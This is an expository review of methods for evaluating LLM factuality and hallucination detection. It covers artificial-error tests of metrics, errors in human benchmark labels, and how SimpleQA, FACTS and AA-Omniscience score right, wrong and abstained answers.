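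In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a metric's score falls steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions people had typed into Google, with reference answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer to make level A0. Software then marked factual details that didn't overlap with the question, and a language model ranked them by importance. The researchers split the top 80% into four groups, and a language model falsified one more group at each level from A1 to A4. In an answer about US independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer describes the colonies freeing themselves from Spanish rule.

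Six open language models acted as judges, grading each answer against the reference from 1 to 5. The alternative was the factual correctness metric of RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. The metric splits the answer and the reference into claims, checks the claims of each against the other, and calculates F1. Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper variant in which an open language model splits the text and a small NLI model checks the claims.

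The table gives the correlation between error level and score, where −1 is perfect. Kendall's tau is based on the share of pairs of answers in which the one with more errors scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims checked by NLI | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
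| Claims checked by NLI | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Llama 3.3 did better when it split text for an NLI checker than when it graded whole answers. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, did worst here and also gave full marks to 62% of the answers in FBI that were edited to contain factual errors.

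However, the test favours methods that count claims. Each level falsifies another group of details, and RAGAS measures roughly what share of the details is still right. A judge limited to five grades may give the lowest one before the last level, or may reasonably give more weight to the fact the user asked for. For example, one question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate. Even at A4, the answer still names the vice president, and the errors concern the constitutional clause, the dates and the number of votes. The experiments are also weak evidence about current judges, because Gharsallah and colleagues first presented them at a workshop in June 2025.

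The paraphrase at A0 is the only edit in this test that keeps the meaning. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge the lack of others and cite Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores given by AlignScore and MiniCheck but affect prompted language models less.

### Whether artificial errors are a fair test

Edits are useful in practice because natural errors can be very rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 hallucinations. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) accepts that natural errors are more valuable, but argues that developers often have too few of them and should test anyway. Edits also let researchers produce as many examples as they need of a rare error type, such as discourse link errors, of which FRANK has very few.

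Labeling examples this way takes little effort, but some of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues checked 50 examples of each edit by hand and found that more than 90% had the right label. Labels can be much less accurate when nobody checks them, as with the negated summaries.

There is some evidence that results on edited text carry over to natural errors. Gabriel and colleagues also tested their metrics on 250 XSum summaries written by a T5 model, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L failed there too. But FEQA, which had responded correctly to injected errors, had a correlation of 0.04 with the level of error in the T5 summaries. A good metric's correlation would be clearly negative. FRANK also found no relation between FEQA's scores and human judgements. A failure on edited text is therefore more reliable evidence about a metric's quality than a pass.

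Retraining FactCC provides stronger evidence that the two skills differ. Chen and colleagues added about 35,000 edited sentences to its training data. Accuracy on antonym swaps in model-written summaries rose by 34 to 71 points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the same summaries without edits changed by −0.2 to +4.4 points, which suggests that the metric had mostly learned to recognize the edits.

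Artificial errors aren't always easier to detect, though. On BUMP, most metrics have an AUC between 50 and 70, compared with 70 to 84 on the model-written summaries in QAGS-CNNDM. Part of this gap comes from the pairing, because a metric can't use length or style to tell apart two summaries that differ by a word or two. Some reference summaries also contained errors before anyone edited them, which lowers the AUC. But some of the errors that workers chose freely were subtle. When one worker changed a "communal elevator shaft" to a "private" one, only four of the twelve metrics scored the edited summary lower. Nine did when another worker replaced the shaft with a staircase.

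How hard errors are to detect depends heavily on how they are made. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), an embedding-based detector raised no false alarms when the wrong answers came from other questions. On HaluEval, whose wrong answers stay close to the source, it flagged every correct answer as well. The paper treats this as a contrast between synthetic and real errors, but *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, classes HaluEval as synthetic too, because HaluEval's builders had a model generate the errors on purpose. Reward-model tests that induce errors have the same problem.

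To show that their edits were realistic, Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare them blind with errors written by an expert. The evaluators had no clear preference in 82.5% of 80 cases. This suggests that a language model can replace a person in writing false answers. But both sets of errors were deliberate, so the comparison doesn't show that either resembles the mistakes models make unprompted.

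Some researchers leave the model's text unedited and change either the source it is checked against or the information the model receives. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) starts with a correct response based on a list of arguments, then deletes one argument from the list. The response now contains an unsupported point in the model's own words, and no one has to label it because the deleted argument is known. PsiloQA, which *Mycelium* calls "semi-natural", withholds information that a model needs to answer a question, so that the model makes its own mistakes. These should be closer to natural errors, but someone has to find and label them.

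## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Apart from the tests on edited text, the results so far compare metrics with human labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, roughly the rate that Honovich and colleagues estimated for TRUE, a perfect metric scores 90%, while metrics that repeat the annotators' mistakes score higher than they should. Random label errors also narrow the gaps between metrics, so at a 10% error rate, two metrics with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 86% and 78%.

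### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

Some labels are plainly wrong. In one example from *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), a SummEval summary is labelled "consistent" although it puts Barcelona six points clear. The article reports instead that the manager is six games away from winning the title.

Other items have no single right label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) describes an article about an offensive tweet by the bookmaker Paddy Power. The company deleted the tweet, and a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." According to the summary, Paddy Power "apologizes". Reasonable readers can disagree about whether the statement was an apology.

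*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests for this distinction. Four annotators labelled 500 NLI items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators had used all three labels, but those who chose "entailment" and "contradiction" later rejected their own explanations, which left only "neutral".

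By this test, 188 of the 500 items had at least one wrong label. Without the wrong labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. These rates are higher than in ordinary data because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that unclear rules about outside knowledge are a major source of ambiguity. In their example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The winner gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain this. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class and require annotators to cite a web page that supplies the missing knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their summaries belong to this class. Another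 class covers sentences with two readings, such as one about a factory "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The year could apply to the move or the protests, but the article gives it only for the protests.

Labels can also be wrong because they measure something other than what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* describes this problem in question answering, where automatic labelling can penalize an answer for including a true detail that the short reference answer lacks. Prompting LLM judges to check whether an answer contains false statements, rather than whether the reference supports it, usually brought their labels closer to a human annotator's.

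A label's reliability depends on who assigned it and how many people agreed on it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), single annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, compared with 89% when two annotators agreed. Nahum and colleagues had crowd workers with minimal qualifications label 400 items from TRUE, and the workers' agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07).

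### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues measured how much bad labels affect the ranking of metrics. They drew 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks: the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench, which add scientific claims and harder reasoning. A language model had first removed statements too vague to check, such as those with an unexplained "it". The researchers then looked for bad labels in three steps:

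1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item. At least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items.
2. Three LLM judges checked the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and sound inferences. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining item together with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable.

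An item counted as mislabelled if both reviewers accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, which was true of 117 items. The model was wrong on another 68, and the remaining 159 were ambiguous. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out careless mistakes.

ClearFacts is the corrected set without the ambiguous items, and GrayFacts consists of those items. The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine ranked checkers, with GrayFacts scored against the original labels. The two R1 models are open models trained on outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

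| Checker | Original labels (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth after the corrections, although it is less than two points behind third place. Its fall behind o1 depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets alone, the corrections only reduced MiniCheck's lead over o1 from 4.3 points to 1.3. o1 led overall mainly because of Hover and CoverBench. On the corrected CoverBench, o1 scored 81.9 and MiniCheck 60.0.

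### Does the review favour language models?

Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one of four language models gave a different label. When all four made the same mistake as the annotator, the wrong label stayed in the data, and any judge that also made that mistake was scored as correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and an LLM judge is right on 800 of the correctly labelled items and 80 of the mislabelled ones, for a true accuracy of 88%. If people review only the labels the judge disputes, they correct 80 and leave 20 wrong labels that match the judge's mistakes, so the judge scores 90%. Another checker with the same true accuracy, but with mistakes unrelated to the judge's, would score about 87%, so the review alone would create a gap of about three points between equally accurate checkers.

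As precautions, Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking and had people make the final decisions. They acknowledge that the uninspected items may contain errors, and they warn against applying their rate of 16% bad items to the original benchmarks. But o1 comes from the same company as two of the flagging models and may share some of their mistakes. The reviewers also read a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully.

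The scores on GrayFacts probably reflect this selection too. Random guessing would score far higher than o1's 9.4. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a language model had argued well against its label, so similar models are likely to disagree with that label too, and removing these items raises their scores. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained specifically for checking, has the highest score on GrayFacts and gained less from the clean-up than o1. Selection is a simpler explanation than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently.

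The review by Nahum and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the human labels are often wrong, because their two experts saw neither the original labels nor the models' verdicts. On the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and its AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. A DeBERTa model trained on other examples from the same datasets fell from second to eighth, perhaps because it had learned the annotators' mistakes. However, the experts reviewed only the items on which the models' combined verdict differed from the label. GPT-4 contributed to that verdict and was also one of the models ranked, so its gain is probably overstated.

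### Whether annotators average over sentences

Most benchmarks count a summary as consistent only if every sentence is. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias. In their example, a summary has two correct sentences and one wrong one, which score 1, 1 and 0. Under the strict rule, the summary gets the lowest of these scores, 0, and fails. But the mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by the overall impression may pass the summary.

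To test this, they had five open language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then correlated the human label for each summary with the minimum and with the mean of its sentence scores. If the models made no mistakes and annotators followed the strict rule, the minimum would match the labels perfectly and the mean would not. The table gives the Pearson correlations, minimum first and mean second.

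| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

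The mean does better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Most of the differences on AggreFact-CNN are tiny, but that doesn't rule out the bias. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge can be wrong before the test becomes unreliable. The limit is 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, while the other two benchmarks have no limit. They estimated each judge's error rate from 25 summaries per benchmark, and every estimate was below the limit. But on AggreFact-CNN, the 95% confidence intervals for all five judges extend above the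 limit.

Both benchmarks with uniform results have other problems. *HaluEval* (2023) has no human verdicts that could be biased, because its "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries from CNN/DM and the others contain deliberate errors. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, which the sentence splitter often broke into fragments. In a hand-labelled sample, 54% of the pieces were fragments or unclear, and only 4% of the texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences. The test depends on mixed texts, because the minimum and the mean are equal when all sentences have the same score.

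For 618 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, the annotators marked individual errors or judged single sentences, and the benchmark's builders derived the overall label by rule. Averaging by annotators therefore can't explain these labels. If one of these summaries is wrongly labeled "consistent", the annotators missed an error rather than noticing it and passing the summary anyway.

A manual review gives more direct evidence of missed errors. Zhang and colleagues selected summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, then checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

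| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries picked out | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Some of the confirmed errors are trivial, such as the stray web page text "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Others are real mistakes, like the one about Barcelona.

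The same pattern appears within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets with human labels for each sentence, TofuEval and MSumBench, and split each sentence into about five short claims. For every judge, the mean score over the claims correlated better with the human label than the minimum did. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum. Some of the human labels were wrong. For example, annotators passed a sentence that cites Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But when the researchers checked 20 sentences that annotators had passed despite a claim all five judges rejected, they confirmed an error in only nine. False alarms by the judges may therefore account for part of the difference between the mean and the minimum.

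### Settling disputed labels in SummEval and QAGS

Atasoy and colleagues reviewed disputed labels in two of TRUE's datasets. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had each judged the summaries, giving a reason for each verdict and quoting the first unsupported words they found. At least one model's verdict differed from the dataset label on 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-CNNDM and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the researchers re-judged all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

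When both models disagreed with the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-CNNDM and 87% on SummEval. When only Gemini disagreed, they sided with it about three-quarters of the time, but they sided with GPT-5 Mini alone in only 8% of cases on QAGS-CNNDM and 30% on SummEval. The published percentages imply that the review overturned 22 labels in QAGS-CNNDM, or 9% of the dataset.

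| Accuracy (%) | Original labels | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-CNNDM | 87.7 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-CNNDM | 86.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9 | 90.7 (estimate) |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7 | 91.0 (estimate) |

The SummEval figures assume that the 142 disputed summaries nobody reviewed would have turned out like the 100 that the authors did review.

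This procedure favours the models more than Seo and colleagues' does. The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They agreed with each other on 87.8% of the QAGS-CNNDM cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, a majority vote decided, with one vote each for the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. With the reviewers split, the models would win three to two whenever both opposed the original label. Both models were also scored against the revised labels, so the gains are better read as upper limits on how much the benchmarks had underestimated them.

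The reviews also changed the labels in opposite directions. Atasoy and colleagues raised the share of QAGS-CNNDM summaries labelled inconsistent from 51.9% to 56.2%. Among the CNN/DM summaries that Seo and colleagues reviewed, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, partly because ambiguous items had been removed.

Sampling could explain some of this difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are unsupported and annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 140 summaries unsupported, 45 of them wrongly, and 860 supported, 5 of them wrongly. Seo and colleagues drew equal numbers from both classes of a dataset in which few summaries are unsupported, so they would mostly find labels that were too strict. The prompts may also explain some of the difference, because Seo and colleagues' models could accept a statement that the document strongly implied, while Atasoy and colleagues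 asked for any information the article did not support.

### What agreement with the labels shows

High agreement shows that a metric can reproduce annotators' verdicts on similar texts, including some of their mistakes, but not that it checks every sentence. If annotators pass summaries that are mostly correct, a metric that averages over sentences can outscore one that follows the benchmark's own strict definition. Developers who need to catch every error should therefore check a metric's apparent false alarms by hand before rejecting the metric.

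Large differences between metrics are more reliable than small ones. In the ranking by Seo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first and Llama 3.1 8B stayed last, 17 points apart before the labels were corrected and 19 after. MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points before the corrections but trailed it by 4.2 afterward. Gaps of about a point, like the one between Jev and Astra on LLM-AggreFact, don't show which checker is better unless someone has reviewed the labels. A fair review would also have to include a random sample of the labels that no model disputed, and the reviewers should not see the original labels or the models' verdicts.

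## Testing models on short factual questions

A language model's answers are easiest to grade when each question asks for a single fact, because an LLM judge only has to compare the reply with a short reference answer. The model being tested normally gets no document or search tool, so it has to rely on parametric knowledge, the information stored in its parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

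*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. Larger models were generally less truthful, probably because they had learned to imitate popular beliefs more closely. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

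*TruthfulQA* no longer separates the leading models, but it raised the question of how to score a model that declines to answer, which every later benchmark has had to deal with. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of a human participant's.

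### How SimpleQA works

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, became the standard test of this kind. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Its writers had to write questions with exactly one answer that would not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, but they could ask in which city the couple met. The writers also saw answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

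A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the LLM judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and blamed the judge for 15 and the third person for 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

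The judge gives one of three grades. The table shows how they apply to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps also Virgil van Dijk |
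| Not attempted | Lacks the full answer but contradicts nothing | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Grading answers to short factual questions is much more reliable than judging a summary. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the judge's grade on two.

The questions can also test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model should get 75% of its answers right when it states 75% confidence in them. All the models in the paper overstated their confidence. How often a model gave the same answer when asked a question 100 times was a better signal of accuracy. For o1-preview, the best model at the time, the frequency of the most common answer was roughly equal to the chance that it was right.

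### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

SimpleQA's question writers tended to reuse question patterns that models had failed on. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that happens to have learned these dates gains almost three percentage points.

Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions.

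| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

Ambiguous or conflicting answers ruled out 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%, about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The selection of questions probably explains much of the difference. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and a question with a faulty reference answer can seem hard because correct answers are marked wrong. Honovich and colleagues had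 found the same pattern in TRUE.

This preference may also have biased the new benchmark against some models. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on it than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher, and Google built both that model and the new benchmark. Average scores hardly changed, because removing faulty questions raised them about as much as removing easy questions lowered them.

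The grading changed too. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted, whereas the old instructions treated it as incorrect.

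Models with a search tool get nearly every question right, so the benchmark is useful only for testing memory. Scores without search have also risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Questions that users ask

Few people need to know when a Colombian municipality was founded. FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that contains the question about *The Rockford Files*, starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Some look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). To avoid easy questions, Cheng and colleagues took the least common topics among them and then filtered the questions in four steps:

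1. A language model removed questions that lacked a single, stable answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and wrote a provisional answer. The question stayed only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer.
3. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered without search. The question stayed only if all five failed to match the provisional answer.
4. Three people checked the question and answer, and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact.

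The final benchmark has 2,104 questions, half of them private. Practically every language model is trained on Wikipedia, so a model that answers wrongly has probably still encountered the fact. Filtering with open-weight models also avoids selecting against the commercial models on the leaderboard. But the third step has the same weakness as the filter in SimpleQA Verified. If Gemini's provisional answer is wrong, five models that give the right one all count as failing, and only the human checkers can keep the faulty question out of the benchmark.

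Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with an accuracy of 76.4%. Two lower-scoring OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, rank differently depending on whether the score includes questions they declined to answer. o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%, but GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% and o3 on only 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%.

### AA-Omniscience and the price of a wrong answer

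When models are graded on accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this with a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess may earn a point that a blank can't. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that gave three different titles, all wrong, for the dissertation of an OpenAI researcher. The 2026 *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that this scoring is one reason models keep making things up.

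*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For instance, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. Models are tested with a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

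The judge uses four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth grade is for abstentions. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, then

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

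hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong gets 0. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures the share of the remaining replies that were wrong.

### One set of answers, three winners

The main score in SimpleQA is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

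| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 88 |
| Accuracy | **60%** | 50% | 10% |
| Right among attempted | 60% | **83%** | **83%** |
| F1 | 0.60 | **0.625** | 0.18 |
| Index | 20 | **40** | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | **2%** |

Accuracy favours A, F1 and the index favour B, and the hallucination rate favours C, which answers hardly any questions.

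The scores differ because each one treats guessing differently. Any guess with a chance of being right raises accuracy on average, but a guess raises the index on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues show that F1 always rewards a guess that is at least 50% likely to be right, but the actual threshold is lower. F1 equals 2c divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. A guess that is right with probability q adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F1. Model B would therefore gain from any guess with more than a 31% chance of being right, and a weak model with an F1 of 0.20 would gain from any guess with more than a 10% chance.

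Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model must get at least 90% of its attempts right to avoid a negative score, which might suit a medical reference tool. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1, and mention 0.5 as a gentler alternative. No penalty is right for every use, so a developer who knows how harmful a mistake would be can recalculate the score from the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers, and get a more useful ranking than any published one.

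The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, and still gets the same 10 wrong. It now has 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. It is no more likely to mislead anyone than before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 33%, because the number of replies that weren't correct has fallen from 50 to 30.

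Real models differ as much as these invented ones. The table uses the results that Haas and colleagues published for SimpleQA Verified. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 12 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28 | 95% |
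| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 3 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41 | 96% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score equally on F1, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. GPT-4o beats Claude Opus 4 on F1 and accuracy but scores far lower on the index. However, the models were not told that wrong answers would be penalized, so the index may be unfair to those that guessed.

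### From version 1 to version 1.1

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but scored lower than Claude because of their hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth with a score of 0, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

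Scores then rose so quickly that some questions were no longer useful for comparing models. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' results page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with a score of 33. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy and released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, for an index of 60. If the benchmark drops 50 questions that the model got right, 30 right and 20 wrong answers remain, and the index falls to 20 although the model hasn't changed.

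As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index (now called the "Net Score") of 67. It also has the highest accuracy, 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Claude Fable 5.2, the leader by net score, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% or so are partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%, which means that when it fails to give a right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store many specialist facts, so its rate is presumably low because it abstains, as model C does.

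Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The index replaces the net score with separate scores for accuracy, weighted at 10%, and the absence of hallucination, weighted at 5%. Models A, B and C would score 6.0, 9.0 and 5.9 out of 15, and a model that always abstained would score 5.

Publishing part of the test seems to have done little harm so far. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original questions. When it launched version 1.1, the 86 models it tested scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers had trained on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

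### A prompt that discourages abstention

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, runs SimpleQA Verified itself and reports plain accuracy, which can understate how much cautious models know. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy therefore could not exceed 18%.

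On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began following each question with an instruction to give a single best guess, with no penalty for mistakes. The instruction starts "This is a guessing game, not a test". The researchers had compared nine such instructions on 12 models. Among the models they tested again, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew all scores from before the change.

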